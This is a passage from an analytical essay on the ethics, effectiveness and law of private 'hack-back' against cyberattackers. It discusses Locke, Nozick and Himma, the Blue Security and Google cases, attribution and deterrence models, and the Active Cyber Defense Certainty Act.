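Locke also explained why people should give this right up. They are bad judges in their own cases, because self-love makes them favor themselves and their friends, and anger leads them to punish others too harshly. A hospital that has just lost its patients' records, for example, isn't well placed to decide calmly whose server to enter. Locke added that the moral law is unwritten, so without a judge it is hard to convince someone that he has misapplied it, and that victims who are in the right are often too weak to enforce their claims. People therefore hand their power to a community with known laws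 and judges.

Locke kept an exception for emergencies. A man may kill a robber who attacks him for his horse or coat, because the law can't intervene in time and no court can give back a life. But if a thief has already stolen everything he owns, he may harm the thief only through the courts. This exception doesn't give victims a general right to recover stolen records by hacking, because data theft seldom involves force against anyone's body. An attack that shut down ventilators would be much closer to the robbery Locke describes.

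Locke appears in places to support self-help when the state can't reach the attacker. He says that where no judge has authority over both sides, the victim's right to fight continues until the aggressor offers peace and repairs the harm. A hospital and a criminal abroad may be in that position. But Locke also says that a political community acts as one body toward outsiders. The public manages any dispute between a member and a foreigner, and an injury to the member "engages the whole in the reparation of it." On that view, the hospital's claim against the attacker passes to its government. Locke also gives the hospital no claim against the firm, since a victim may seek reparation only from the person who did the harm.

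### Nozick on protective agencies

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick started from something close to Locke's state of nature and asked what people could arrange without a government. He argued that victims who enforce their own rights give themselves the benefit of the doubt and overestimate their losses. The other side then feels wronged and retaliates, and neither can be sure that the other has finished. Nozick thought such feuds could start even when everyone agreed on the facts, and would have more opportunity to start when the facts were unclear, as they usually are in a cyberattack.

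Others may join a victim's defense out of friendship or public spirit, or in exchange for something. Nozick expected people to form mutual-protection associations, and later agencies that defend paying clients. A security provider already resembles such an agency. But an association that acted whenever a member claimed to be a victim would soon be fighting for its most quarrelsome and paranoid members, so it needs a way to check members' claims.

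Nozick also assumed that agencies would make clients give up private retaliation by refusing to defend them if the target struck back. The economist Murray Rothbard, writing in Mises Daily, thought this was far from self-evident, since each agency would decide for itself in the market. Security companies could likewise differ, and one might drop a client that hacked back while a rival advertised hacking back as a service.

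In Nozick's theory, a protection agency takes on the character of a state when it controls how outsiders may treat its clients. Reason's review of *Anarchy, State and Utopia* describes this as deciding how to deal with accused clients even when the accuser isn't a client. Nozick justified this control by the risk to innocent people. Someone who enforces his rights by an unreliable procedure may punish the wrong person, so the people he might punish, and the agency protecting them, may forbid him to use it on them. But they owe him something in return. According to EBSCO's summary of the theory, the agencies would compensate people for prohibiting activities that might involve risk.

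The firm's government could use this argument against the hospital's provider. An address and a time can't distinguish a guilty owner from an innocent one, so entering servers on that evidence is an unreliable procedure. The danger to the firm is the same whether or not the hospital's own government can catch the thief, so the hospital may not break in either way. But if the hospital's government forbids hack-back and offers no effective alternative, Nozick's reasoning suggests that it should compensate the hospital, perhaps by paying for its recovery.

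A foreign government might also be sheltering the thief. It would then resemble the outlaw agencies that sell protection to criminals, described in Libertarianism.org's essay on *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. Nozick and Rothbard agreed that law-abiding agencies may suppress outlaw agencies by force. That principle would more readily justify action by the hospital's government than by the hospital itself.

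### Himma on tracing attacks through innocent people's machines

Himma argues against the "invasive traceback," in which a victim enters hijacked machines, one after another, to find out where an attack began. He does not object to looking up an address in a public register. Tracing an attack seems less harmful than deleting files or crashing a server, so his argument against it is a serious challenge to hack-back.

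Himma argues that self-defense can't justify a traceback because a traceback doesn't stop the attack. The defender even has a reason to let the attack continue, since the trail may vanish when it ends. Himma therefore considers necessity, which allows someone to infringe an innocent person's rights to achieve a much greater good. In his example, an attacker stands on a neighbor's land and throws firebombs at a house with a child inside. If running onto the land without permission is the only way to stop the attacker, the parent may do it, because the trespass does almost no harm to the neighbor and saves the child's life.

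Tracebacks pass part of this test. Himma thinks bringing a criminal to justice far outweighs a brief digital trespass, provided the defender looks only at what he needs to identify the attacker. He also thinks the police usually respond too slowly to trace an attack in progress. But a traceback must be reasonably likely to succeed, and the victim must have adequate evidence of this before he acts. Each extra machine that an attacker hides behind lowers the chance of success, so Himma concludes that private victims ordinarily may not use invasive tracebacks.

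Himma based his estimate of success on the technology of 2004, and he accepted that better tools could change the answer. Google later traced its intruders to a server in Taiwan, so a capable victim can sometimes trace an attack further than he expected. Better tools wouldn't remove the need for evidence, though. A provider that can't explain why a traceback is likely to work can't justify itself to the firm whose server it enters. Himma's test is also harder to pass than he suggests, because the only alternative he considers is help from the police, and the hospital could also ask the firm for its logs.

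He is less convincing about worst cases. He says that if the hijacked machines included computers used by North Korean officials, a private traceback could raise tensions with a state that is seeking nuclear weapons. He admits that this might not happen, but argues that victims can't estimate its probability and so can't know that the benefits outweigh the harm. That standard would rule out almost any act, since almost any act has some small chance of leading to catastrophe. The risk should count against a traceback only if the victim has a specific reason for alarm, such as an address that belongs to a foreign ministry.

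The same demand for evidence is more persuasive when a countermeasure does damage. In *Targeting the innocent* (2004), Himma argues that victims usually can't predict the consequences of aggressive countermeasures well enough to show that the benefits will significantly outweigh the harm to innocent people.

### Lin's six arguments

Lin thought the case against hacking back was familiar and the case for it underdeveloped. His 2016 paper spends more time on the case for it but takes no side. It examines arguments about self-defense, attribution, escalation, public health, practical effects and the rule of law. Lin was less neutral in the press. Stanford CIS's *Hitting back at hackers* quotes him as saying there is "a moral case for hacking back," though he thought the case for its legality and effectiveness was weaker.

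Lin calls self-defense the most important argument for hacking back. He argues that people may defend themselves even if the police are only a minute away, and the police are unlikely to rescue anyone from a cyberattack. He distinguishes this from vigilantism, which means acting when the courts could reliably provide a remedy, or using unnecessary force. He also considers the objection that an automatic counterattack is like a booby trap, which would harm a lost child as readily as a burglar. He replies that a hack-back would very rarely kill anyone and that innocent visitors don't get through a company's defenses by accident. The second point may hold for the intruder, but it doesn't cover an innocent firm whose server the intruder is using.

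As a fallback, Lin suggests that even an unjustified hack-back might be civil disobedience against a law that leaves victims without a remedy. But civil disobedience is usually public, and he notes that very few organizations, if any, admit to hacking back.

Lin argues that requiring complete certainty about attribution is too strict. A soldier may shoot back at a sniper without knowing who the sniper is, and the police may use force against someone who was coerced into an armed robbery. His argument works for stopping an attack, because the defender only has to know which machine is doing the harm. It doesn't justify searching a server or retaliating, because the victim would then need to know who owns the machine and what the owner has done. Lin partly concedes this. He compares going after an attacker who has left the scene to shooting at a fleeing robber, which seems a matter for the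 police, but then suggests that police inaction may return the task to the victim.

Critics also worry about escalation, in which a company's counterattack starts a conflict between states. Lin points to a 1986 judgment of the International Court of Justice, *Nicaragua v. United States*, which distinguished an armed attack from a "mere frontier incident." He compares such incidents to jostling in a crowd, where someone might push back but shouldn't throw a punch. He also says that international cyberattacks had gone on for more than two decades without leading to war. If escalation does follow, he thinks the victim is no more to blame than a mugging victim whose resistance leads to further injuries. That comparison leaves out the people who had no say in the company's decision but are put at risk when it provokes a foreign government.

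The **public health** argument likens botnets to contagious diseases, so that installing security patches on infected computers without asking their owners would resemble compulsory medical treatment. Lin suggests that careless owners may be partly responsible for what happens to their machines, though he acknowledges that this conflicts with his objections elsewhere to blaming victims. A more basic problem is that the argument would let anyone patch any infected machine, whether or not it had attacked them. It therefore has little bearing on victims' rights and better supports giving a public agency the power to clean up botnets.

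The argument from **practical effects** is that hacking back doesn't work, may destroy evidence, and is something most companies can't do. Lin replies that deterring only criminals who want money would be a good start, that companies could hire security firms, and that judges could issue warrants beforehand or review urgent cases afterward. He treats deterrence as an open empirical question. He also mentions retributive justice as a possible reason to hack back, but retribution is a form of punishment, which a right of defense doesn't include.

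### May a state that fails to protect victims forbid self-help?

The argument from the rule of law is that citizens gave up the private use of force in return for the state's protection, so a company that hacks back breaks the agreement. Lin answers that if the state can't protect people from a particular threat, part of its monopoly on force may return to them. He quotes an FBI official, Joseph Bonavolonta, on the bureau's advice to ransomware victims: "we often advise people to just pay the ransom." It seems unfair to give victims that advice and then prosecute one who fights back. Lin had argued for this position in 2015 in *Should Washington Allow Companies to Strike Back Against Hackers?*, a debate with the political scientist Heather Roff, who opposed letting companies strike back.

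Locke supports this argument less than he might seem to. He wrote that people who hold power in trust forfeit it when they manifestly neglect its purpose. But the power then returns to the community, not to each injured member, and the community can use it only after the government has dissolved. He also said that a state of war exists where officials openly twist the law to protect wrongdoers. Failing to catch most hackers is a different kind of failure. The police leave many burglaries unsolved, and few people think burglary victims may therefore search other people's houses.

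The argument shows that a government which forbids self-help owes victims something, whether faster assistance, a lawful way to act or compensation. It also leaves the attacker little ground to complain if a victim enters the attacker's own laptop to stop the attack. But it can't justify entering the firm's server. The firm had no part in the agreement between the hospital and its government, and it doesn't lose its rights because that government failed.

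### Which measures can a victim justify?

Decoys on the victim's own network need no special justification. A beacon that reports only an address is also fairly easy to defend morally, because it reveals little about the machine's owner, who may be innocent, and interferes with nothing on the machine. The moral case for it is stronger than the legal one, which is disputed.

Entering a server to observe it is permissible only in unusual cases. The attack should still be under way, the provider should have good reason to think it will find the attacker, and the server's owner should be out of reach. The provider should also ignore files unrelated to the attack. These conditions could be looser for the thief's own laptop, since he has given up some of his claim to be left alone, but the provider has to know the laptop is his.

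Deleting records requires good evidence that it would prevent harm, which is hard to obtain because other copies may exist. Retrieving the only surviving copy is easier to justify because the victim gets back something he needs.

Disabling a machine can be legitimate while it is doing serious harm, if the victim can't block the attack and can keep the damage small. For example, a hospital might be justified in disabling machines that are cutting off its emergency systems with a flood of traffic, even if they belong to innocent people, but it would have to stop when the flood ended.

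## Does striking back stop attacks, and whom does it hit?

Striking back has persuaded some attackers to stop and has produced useful evidence. It has also provoked much larger attacks, and much of the damage fell on bystanders. Parker (2022) notes in *Shot in the Dark*, a law article on proposals to legalize hack-back, that there are few good examples because the practice is illegal. But reporters covered two cases in some detail at the time, one involving a small Israeli company and the other Google.

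### Blue Security and the spammers

Blue Security was a startup that tried to make junk email more trouble than it was worth. About 500,000 people installed its browser tool, Blue Frog, and used it to report spam. *Under Attack, Spam Fighter Folds* (Singel, 2006) reports that the company then asked the spammers, the businesses they advertised and their internet providers to take its users off the mailing lists. If that failed, it wrote a script that each recipient could use to send an opt-out request to the advertised website, so hundreds of thousands of requests could arrive at once. If the site offered no other way to get in touch, the script typed the request into an order form.

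Blue Frog's effect was close to flooding, and spammers called it a denial-of-service attack, though it didn't break into anything. Specialists disagreed about whether it was legal. Anne Mitchell, who ran an institute on spam policy, thought filling in the order forms broke computer crime laws. Peter Swire, a law professor who had joined the company's advisory board, said the federal CAN-SPAM Act gave him the right to send one opt-out request for each spam message.

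At first the method seemed to work. Six of the ten largest spam operations began using Blue Security's software to remove the company's users from their lists, a figure eWeek later repeated. Swire, who was not neutral, estimated that the method affected 25 percent of spam. A self-described Russian spammer told Wired News that the requests were easy to handle but time-consuming.

On May 2, 2006, a spammer known as PharmaMaster retaliated against Blue Security. He used a network of hijacked computers to flood the company's database servers, and exploited a little-known feature of Cisco routers to block its home page for anyone outside Israel. He also bombarded some of the company's users with spam. He had probably identified them by running a mailing list through Blue Security's removal tool and noting which addresses disappeared.

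The flood also took down hundreds of thousands of websites and mail servers hosted by Tucows, a large domain registrar. When Blue Security realized its home page was unreachable, it posted a message on its old blog, hosted by TypePad. Half an hour later PharmaMaster attacked TypePad too, and thousands of other blogs went offline. Vijayan (2006) reported in Computerworld that some security experts doubted Blue Security's account of the attack and suspected the company of deflecting criticism of its response.

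Blue Security closed the service about two weeks after the attack began. Its chief executive, Eran Reshef, told Singel that major websites would go down within days if he carried on, and said, "This is not the decision a commercial entity can make." In a statement reproduced in Schneier (2006), *Spammers Win One*, Reshef said the spammers would resume their attacks as soon as the service returned. Krebs (2006), in *Blue Security Kicked While It's Down*, reported that the company's site went down within minutes of its farewell notice, and that the escalating attack knocked thousands more sites offline.

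Others soon proposed a successor, Black Frog, built on a peer-to-peer network. A critic on CircleID called it a botnet and predicted that it would hurt bystanders.

Most of the biggest spammers had complied with Blue Security's demands, but its campaign still failed. A victim who strikes at many attackers needs every capable one to back down, because one who refuses can do enough damage to end the campaign.

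### Google and the server in Taiwan

Google entered its intruders' server in Taiwan and gathered information but, as far as anyone has reported, disrupted nothing. According to NDTV's *The unproved charge in Google's China stance* (2010), its engineers were investigating break-ins to Gmail accounts when they saw on the server the aftermath of attacks on at least 33 other companies, including Adobe, Northrop Grumman and Juniper Networks. Google alerted US intelligence and law enforcement officials and helped them assemble evidence that the organizers were in mainland China.

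This was a real gain, since no victim could have seen how broad the campaign was from its own logs. But it didn't establish who was responsible. A Google executive said it had taken "a few seconds" to determine that the attacks really came from mainland China. Weeks later, the company's engineers still couldn't prove that the Chinese government was behind them or say what the intruders had wanted. James Lewis, a Washington analyst who was confident of the government's guilt, conceded that the evidence wouldn't hold up in court.

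Google threatened to close its operations in China. The Obama administration held back, partly because it didn't want to confront Beijing without stronger evidence. NDTV reports no retaliation for the search of the server, and doesn't say who owned the machine or whether the search harmed it. Google may have avoided the kind of retaliation Blue Security faced because it only searched the server. Google was also much harder to knock offline, and its intruders may not have wanted a public fight.

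### Attribution in minutes and in weeks

Investigators start with indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses, malicious files and unusual logins. They use these to reconstruct the incident, then compare the attackers' techniques with those of known groups (ORF America, 2023). Few attackers are caught in the act, so investigators often have no live observations of the network. Governments can add intelligence from other sources. American University's *The Evolution of Cyber Attribution* classes this as a political method of attribution, and malware analysis as a technical one.

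Within minutes, the hospital's provider can usually identify the machine receiving the records, which is enough to block the connection. It might also recognize malicious code, but other groups can copy or buy code, so a match is only a lead. Over the following days and weeks, the provider can ask hosting companies for records, compare notes with other victims and bring in the police. It should become more confident about who attacked, though Google's experience shows that it may still be well short of proof.

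Private companies are at a disadvantage in identifying attackers because they see few attacks. Parker points out that the National Security Agency (NSA) and the FBI deal with so many that they learn to recognize patterns, which they can check against other intelligence. Rick Ledgett, a former deputy director of the NSA, recalled that companies had brought him wrong attributions that they thought were solid.

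Governments also misidentify attackers. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) describes Solar Sunrise, a 1998 investigation into the theft of sensitive data from US military networks. The attacks came through Abu Dhabi while the United States was preparing for possible military action in Iraq. Investigators at first blamed Iraq, and the government sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, but the culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

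A misidentification of this kind is one of three errors the article distinguishes. Another is a false alarm, as in 2018, when the Democratic National Committee told the FBI that Russian hackers seemed to be trying to get into its voter database. The intruders were testers hired by the party's Michigan branch. The third is failure to detect an attack. The Stuxnet worm damaged Iranian centrifuges for more than a year while the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineers or sabotage by insiders.

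### False flags and shared machines

Attackers can plant evidence that points to someone else, a tactic called a false flag. According to US officials, Russian military intelligence attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses. In another case, Russian hackers used Iranian tools to break into organizations in the Middle East. Because investigators recognize a group by its habits, a rival can mislead them by imitating those habits.

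Baliga and colleagues extend their model to cover false flags and find that, other things being equal, attackers prefer to mimic a group that is aggressive and easy to identify, because evidence against such a group is more convincing. China's reputation has had this effect. In 2009 researchers traced GhostNet, an infiltration of government and commercial networks around the world, to China, but they couldn't rule out that another state was working from there to mislead them. This doubt also helps real Chinese attackers deny responsibility.

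The chain of hijacked machines between attacker and victim can also be long. Parker cites a report that some sophisticated attackers pass through as many as 30. He imagines Sony tracing a North Korean attack through most of the chain and disabling what it takes to be a command-and-control server in Malaysia, but the server belongs to a hospital in Kuala Lumpur. A single mistake late in an otherwise competent investigation could lead to this outcome.

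A defender who finds the right machine can still harm the wrong people if the attacker rents space on a shared server. One address may serve hundreds of unrelated websites, so it identifies the hosting company but not the customer who is misbehaving. Raghavan and colleagues warn that damage is hard to confine in shared hosting and in content delivery networks, which store copies of many companies' web pages on servers around the world.

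### A worked example

How certain a defender must be before striking back depends on the benefit of a correct strike, *B*, and the harm of a wrong one, *H*. If *p* is the probability that the target is the attacker's own machine, a strike has positive expected value only if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*, or equivalently, if *p* is greater than *H*/(*B* + *H*).

All the figures in this table are invented. They apply to the hospital whose records are flowing to an unfamiliar server.

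| Measure | *p* | *B* | *H* | Minimum *p* | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disable the server within minutes | 20% | $200,000 | $300,000 | 60% | −$200,000 |
| Disable it three weeks later | 70% | $50,000 | $300,000 | 86% | −$55,000 |
| Use a beacon that reports an address | 20% | $40,000 | $5,000 | 11% | +$4,000 |

Disabling the server at once fails the test because the provider knows too little. Three weeks later the provider knows much more, but disabling the server still fails because the thief already has the records and there is less to gain. The beacon passes even at 20 percent because a mistake would do little harm.

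The benefit of striking is only what it adds to the hospital's other options. If blocking the connection would save $190,000 of the $200,000, disabling the server adds only $10,000, and the provider would need to be about 97 percent sure it had the right machine. The formula, however, leaves out any benefit from hitting the wrong machine. If the thief is working through an innocent firm's server, disabling it might still stop the theft. Counting the $200,000 benefit whether the server belongs to the thief or the firm improves the first result, but it is still a loss of $40,000.

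The result also depends on whose losses the hospital counts. Most of *H* falls on the firm and its customers. If the hospital expected to pay only $30,000 of the $300,000, perhaps because the firm would never learn who crashed its server, the strike would look profitable at 20 percent. A company that counts only its own losses will therefore strike too often, even setting aside the moral limits on harming bystanders.

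### Deterrence with several suspects

Supporters of hack-back can answer that the table leaves out deterrence. A strike that loses money today might pay for itself by discouraging later attacks. The usual objection is that poor attribution weakens the threat. If retaliation would cost an attacker $1 million but he has only a 10 percent chance of facing it, his expected penalty is $100,000, and any attack worth more than that to him still makes sense.

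Baliga and colleagues argue that this objection is correct but misses how attackers affect each other. Their model has one defender and several potential attackers. At most one attacker gets a chance to strike, and he decides whether to take it. The defender then sees a signal, representing all the evidence about whether an attack occurred and who was behind it. She uses the signal and what she knows of each suspect's usual behavior to decide whether to retaliate and against whom.

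A defender who retaliates gains *y* if the suspect is guilty. If the suspect is innocent, she also incurs a penalty of 1, which leaves her with a net loss of 1 − *y*. If she believes the suspect is guilty with probability *β*, she retaliates when *y* is greater than 1 − *β*. This is the same test as in the hospital example, with *B* equal to *y* and *H* equal to 1 − *y*. An attacker also loses 1 if he suffers retaliation, so he attacks when his gain exceeds the amount by which attacking raises his risk of retaliation.

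If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects him more after any attack and suspects everyone else less. The others then face less retaliation, so they attack more often too. A defender who concentrates on her most notorious enemy therefore makes it easier for the others to attack.

### When better detection weakens deterrence

Better evidence doesn't always help the defender in this model. In the article's first example, Iran is the defender, and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers. Iran must be more than 75 percent sure who attacked before it retaliates. At first, Iran misses a third of each attacker's attacks. The Israeli attacks it detects all look Israeli, while the Saudi attacks it detects are equally likely to look Israeli or Saudi. Iran then learns to detect every Israeli attack, but the ones it used to miss now look Saudi.

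| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Israeli attacks that Iran misses | 1 in 3 | None |
| Israeli attacks that look Saudi | None | 1 in 3 |
| Opportunities that Israel takes | 80% | 100% |
| Opportunities that Saudi Arabia takes | 50% | 100% |
| Iran's response | Retaliates against the apparent attacker | Never retaliates |

Before the change, an attack that looks Israeli is Israeli about 76 percent of the time, just enough for Iran to retaliate. An attack that looks Saudi is certainly Saudi. The threat of retaliation stops Israel and Saudi Arabia from attacking when they have little to gain.

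After the change, if neither country altered its behavior, only about 38 percent of the attacks that look Saudi would be Saudi. Iran stops retaliating for them, so Saudi Arabia attacks at every opportunity. Some of those extra attacks look Israeli, which lowers Iran's confidence that an Israeli-looking attack is Israeli to about 62 percent. Iran stops retaliating for those too, so Israel no longer has any reason to hold back.

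The second example has only one attacker. The United States retaliates for some apparent attacks from North Korean servers, although half of them are false alarms. It then discovers a snippet of code that only North Korea uses, but can find it in only a quarter of attacks. When the snippet is missing, the United States begins to doubt that North Korea was responsible, or that there was an attack at all. It retaliates less often in those cases, and North Korea attacks at a third of its opportunities, up from a quarter.

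In the model, deterrence always improves when a defender has fewer false alarms, detects more attacks whose perpetrators she can identify, or misses attacks she would otherwise have blamed on the wrong party. These results concern only deterrence. The hospital would still benefit from detecting more intrusions, because it could block them.

The examples show that better detection can backfire, but they don't measure how often it does. Their numbers were chosen to produce the effect, and they assume that attackers know roughly what the defender can see. The model's defender is also a single state that would willingly retaliate if it knew who was guilty. Slides about the model from the research company NSI (2019) leave for the future the question of what happens when offense belongs to government but defense is spread across private companies. If thousands of companies could strike back, a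 criminal might move from a victim known for retaliating to one that isn't. That would make the first company safer but might not reduce crime overall.

Under the model, even a state should not hit back every time. A defender who can commit to a policy in advance should retaliate more readily after some kinds of attack, but perhaps less readily when the evidence is especially ambiguous. She should focus on the adversaries who are easiest to deter, who may not be the most aggressive. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky warn in *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works* that answering every cyberattack with "a big cudgel" risks hitting the wrong party and starting a catastrophic conflict.

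### When the attacker hits back

The attacker can also retaliate, a possibility that neither the hospital calculation nor the model includes. Ledgett has warned companies about what military strategists call escalation dominance, the ability to win each round as a conflict grows. A company that strikes back often doesn't know whether it is dealing with a teenager, a criminal gang or a state. Blue Security learned who it was dealing with only after the flood began. The hospital would have to subtract the expected harm of retaliation from the benefit of even a correct strike.

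Governments face retaliation too. When the FBI and its partners moved to disrupt Flax Typhoon, a China-based hacking operation, the attackers flooded them with traffic. Raghavan and colleagues write that the attackers gave up only once they realized they were attacking the FBI, and that a private company wouldn't have this protection. They don't explain how anyone learned why the attackers stopped. If their account is right, though, the attackers were willing to fight until they knew who the defender was. PharmaMaster knew whom he was attacking and continued after the company had surrendered.

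### Low-harm measures and skilled firms

Proponents reply that these dangers come mostly from destructive measures taken by unskilled people. A skilled firm is more likely to identify the right machine, which raises *p*, and a measure that only gathers information reduces *H*. Parker discusses such a proposal by Jeremy and Ariel Rabkin, who would have federal agencies authorize particular cybersecurity firms. They thought the most promising tactics only gathered information.

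Parker agrees that choosing the firms would mostly keep out what he calls loose cannons, and he thinks the plan may carry the lowest risk of those he examines. But he doubts that a handful of firms using one modest technique would make much difference. Google's search in Taiwan supports both points. It revealed dozens of victims and caused no reported damage, but few firms could have done the same, and it didn't stop the people responsible.

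Some techniques avoid entering the attacker's systems by waiting for the thief to make contact. *Passive Hack-Back Strategies for Cyber Attribution* (Weinberg, 2025) covers beacons and honeytokens. Honeytokens are fake passwords or keys with no legitimate use, so if someone tries one, the defender knows that a thief has it and can record where the attempt came from. The hospital could plant one among its records tonight without harming an innocent firm whose server relayed the records.

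These techniques work only if the thief opens or uses what he stole without noticing the trap, on a machine that can send a signal back. A careful thief can prevent the signal by reading the files on a computer with no internet connection. Weinberg evaluated his prototypes in simulated attacker environments, which can't show how often real criminals make these mistakes.

Some "passive" measures can also do harm. Weinberg's list includes malformed files designed to crash the software that opens them. Stolen data can reach many people, so a journalist or another victim might open such a file. The proponents' reply holds for honeytokens and for beacons that report an address, but not for every measure called passive.

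Mild measures may also do little to deter attacks. In the model of Baliga and colleagues, giving the defender a more destructive weapon always strengthens deterrence, but giving her a milder one can weaken it, because she may use the milder weapon in doubtful cases where she would otherwise have used the stronger one. This matters less for a company that currently does nothing, since a small risk of exposure is more of a threat than no risk, but it would matter if companies began planting beacons instead of reporting attacks to the police.

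### What data are missing

There appears to be no public count of private counterattacks or of how many hit the right machine. The known cases are probably unrepresentative, but it is hard to say in which direction. A company would have good legal reasons to keep quiet whether it broke into the correct server and stopped a theft or crashed an innocent firm's server, and the innocent firm might never learn why its server had gone down. Blue Security's failure became public because other people's websites went down too.

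To learn whether striking back stops attacks, researchers would need to compare victims who did it with similar victims who only blocked the attack and called the police. Without that comparison, even a full count of successes and failures wouldn't show whether an attacker stopped because of the counterattack or because he already had what he wanted. To test deterrence, researchers would have to follow attackers across many victims and see whether those who met resistance gave up or went elsewhere.

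In 2021 members of the Senate Finance Committee introduced a bill directing the Department of Homeland Security to study the risks and benefits of legalizing some private hack-backs. The companies with the most relevant experience would have to admit to probable crimes to contribute, so a useful study would need to promise them anonymity or immunity.

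## What would the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act have allowed?

The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act would have exempted beacons in stolen files from the CFAA. It would also have given victims a defense against federal hacking charges if they entered an attacker's own computer to gather information. It would have done little for victims whose attackers were working through an innocent party's machine, as attackers usually do.

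Representative Tom Graves, a Georgia Republican, released a first draft of the bill in March 2017 and a second, the *Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act 2.0*, in May. In October he and Kyrsten Sinema, then an Arizona Democrat, introduced the *Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act* (2017) in the House as H.R. 4036. Graves reintroduced it in June 2019 as H.R. 3270, the *Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act* (2019), with the same operative clauses. The main change was in the introductory findings, where the sponsors cited the number of computer fraud cases the Justice Department had prosecuted in a year as evidence that law enforcement wasn't deterring hackers. They updated that number from 153 in 2015 to 165 in 2017.

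### Beacons that leave with stolen files

The bill would have added a subsection (k) to the CFAA, exempting a defender who uses a beacon, meaning a program, code or command that sends back data to identify the source of an intrusion. The beacon had to start out on the defender's computer, and an unauthorized user had to copy or remove it. It could not destroy data, impair the "essential operating functionality" of the attacker's system, or intentionally create a back door, a hidden way into the machine.

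The exemption covered all of section 1030, which contains both the crimes and the right to sue, so a victim who stayed within the limits would have been safe from CFAA charges and CFAA lawsuits. Forscey (2017), in *New ‘Hack Back’ Legislation Makes Improvements and Raises New Questions*, considered this the bill's most important contribution, because it would have ended the argument over whether a victim gains unauthorized access to a machine when the thief carries the code there himself. Levine (2017), in *The Hack Back Bill in Congress is Better Than You’d Expect*, couldn't see why harmless bait needed an exemption. A reader suggested that an attacker might otherwise claim the bait was an unauthorized change to his own computer, and Levine agreed that this made sense.

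The bill's definition of "attributional data" included log files, user names and malware samples, so the exemption would apparently have let a beacon search the thief's machine for them as well as report the machine's address. The May draft had covered only code that a thief "removed." The bill added "copied," an important change because a data thief usually leaves the original behind. The draft had also ruled out any impairment of the attacker's system, while the bill ruled out only impairment of essential functions. The exemption would still not have covered a booby trap that wipes the thief's disk, because the trap destroys data.

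The bill's limit on impairment mentioned only the attacker's system, so a beacon that crashed an innocent firm's server without destroying any data might still have qualified.

### Who could enter an attacker's computer, and for what purpose?

For anything beyond beacons, the bill offered a defense to prosecution. A defendant could escape conviction by showing that what he did was an "active cyber defense measure," a term the bill defined much more narrowly than most writers do. It meant entering "the computer of the attacker" without authorization to gather information for one of three purposes:

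- to establish who was responsible and share this with US law enforcement or cybersecurity agencies
- to disrupt continuing unauthorized activity against the defender's own network
- to monitor the attacker in order to develop better defenses

Only a "defender" could order such a measure, meaning the victim of a "persistent unauthorized intrusion." Neither adjective nor noun had a definition. Robert Chesney, a law professor at the University of Texas, reviewed the March draft in Lawfare's *Legislative Hackback*. He thought "persistent" might refer to one long stay in a network, a series of visits by the same intruder, or both. Herb Lin (2017), in *More on the Active Defense Certainty Act*, asked whether three break-ins with three different pieces of malware would count. (He is a cyber policy scholar at Stanford, not the philosopher Patrick Lin.)

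Chesney and Herb Lin also disagreed about whether a flood of traffic counts as an intrusion. Chesney thought it didn't, because a flood overwhelms a system without penetrating it. Lin replied that the attacker's data packets must enter the system to overload it. If Chesney was right, the bill would have given no legal defense to a hospital whose emergency systems were under a flood it couldn't filter, although such a hospital has one of the strongest moral claims to act.

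The bill was also ambiguous about disruption, one of its three permitted purposes. Herb Lin asked whether the March draft let a victim turn off an attack or only collect information to help stop it. Forscey thought the October bill had settled this in favor of disruption, though he found it unclear whether defenders could disrupt anything inside the attacker's own systems. The bill's wording suggests that victims could only collect information, because the phrase "to gather information in order to" comes before all three purposes. Under this reading, a victim could copy a list of stolen passwords from the attacker's laptop and reset them on its own network, but couldn't shut the laptop down.

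The sponsors evidently wanted more than that. They said the bill would let victims "retrieve and destroy stolen files," according to The Washington Times (2019). Some of the text supports them, since the bill forbade destroying information that "does not belong to the victim," a qualification with little point unless victims could destroy their own. But a defendant would still have had to persuade a court that deleting files was part of gathering information. He would also have had to address what it means to own data, a question Orin Kerr put to Stewart Baker. Patient records, for example, might belong to the hospital, the patients or both.

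### Which acts stayed forbidden?

Seven kinds of conduct would have cost a defender the protection of the bill.

| Conduct | State of mind |
|---|---|
| Destroying or disabling information on another's computer that isn't the victim's | Intentional |
| Doing more on an intermediary system than reconnaissance for attribution requires | Intentional |
| Causing "intrusive or remote access" to an intermediary system | Intentional |
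| Persistently disrupting someone's internet connection and causing damage listed in the CFAA | Intentional |
| Causing physical injury or financial loss listed in the CFAA | Reckless |
| Creating a threat to public health or safety | None needed |
| Affecting government computers or others with national security information | None needed |

The March draft had only three exclusions, for destroying information, injuring someone and threatening public health or safety, and none depended on intent. Chesney objected that a defender could lose all protection through an accident. The sponsors responded by adding "intentionally" and "recklessly," which led to the opposite complaint. According to Just Security's *Hacking Back in Black*, Andrea Little Limbago, a social scientist at the security firm Endgame, thought defenders would take more risks if they could escape liability by denying that they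 meant harm. Levine, who liked the bill, also pointed out that a defender could wipe every disk on an innocent network and call it a mistake.

The exclusion for financial loss could have removed much of the bill's protection. Even a search that changed nothing could cost the computer's owner more than the CFAA's $5,000 threshold, so a defendant might have had to show that he wasn't reckless about causing that loss. The bill also didn't exempt the attacker's own losses from this exclusion.

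The bill's treatment of intermediary systems was especially confusing. It defined an "intermediary computer" as one used to launch or hide the attack but not "under the ownership or primary control of the attacker." That would probably have included a hijacked office server that its owner still uses every day, but probably not a server the attacker rents, since the attacker controls it even though a hosting company owns it.

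The bill seemed to allow some reconnaissance on intermediary computers, because its legal defense excluded only reconnaissance beyond what attribution requires. But the defense also excluded any intentional "intrusive or remote access" to those computers. Forscey concluded that they were "fair game," but asked what access the second rule could forbid that the first didn't allow. Just Security asked whether defenders would in effect need the owner's consent, and doubted that many owners would give it. The two rules can coexist if reconnaissance means scanning a computer from outside or inspecting it with consent. "Fair game" is therefore too strong, since a defender who knowingly logged in to an innocent firm's server would have lost the defense.

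### The FBI's role and the expiry clause

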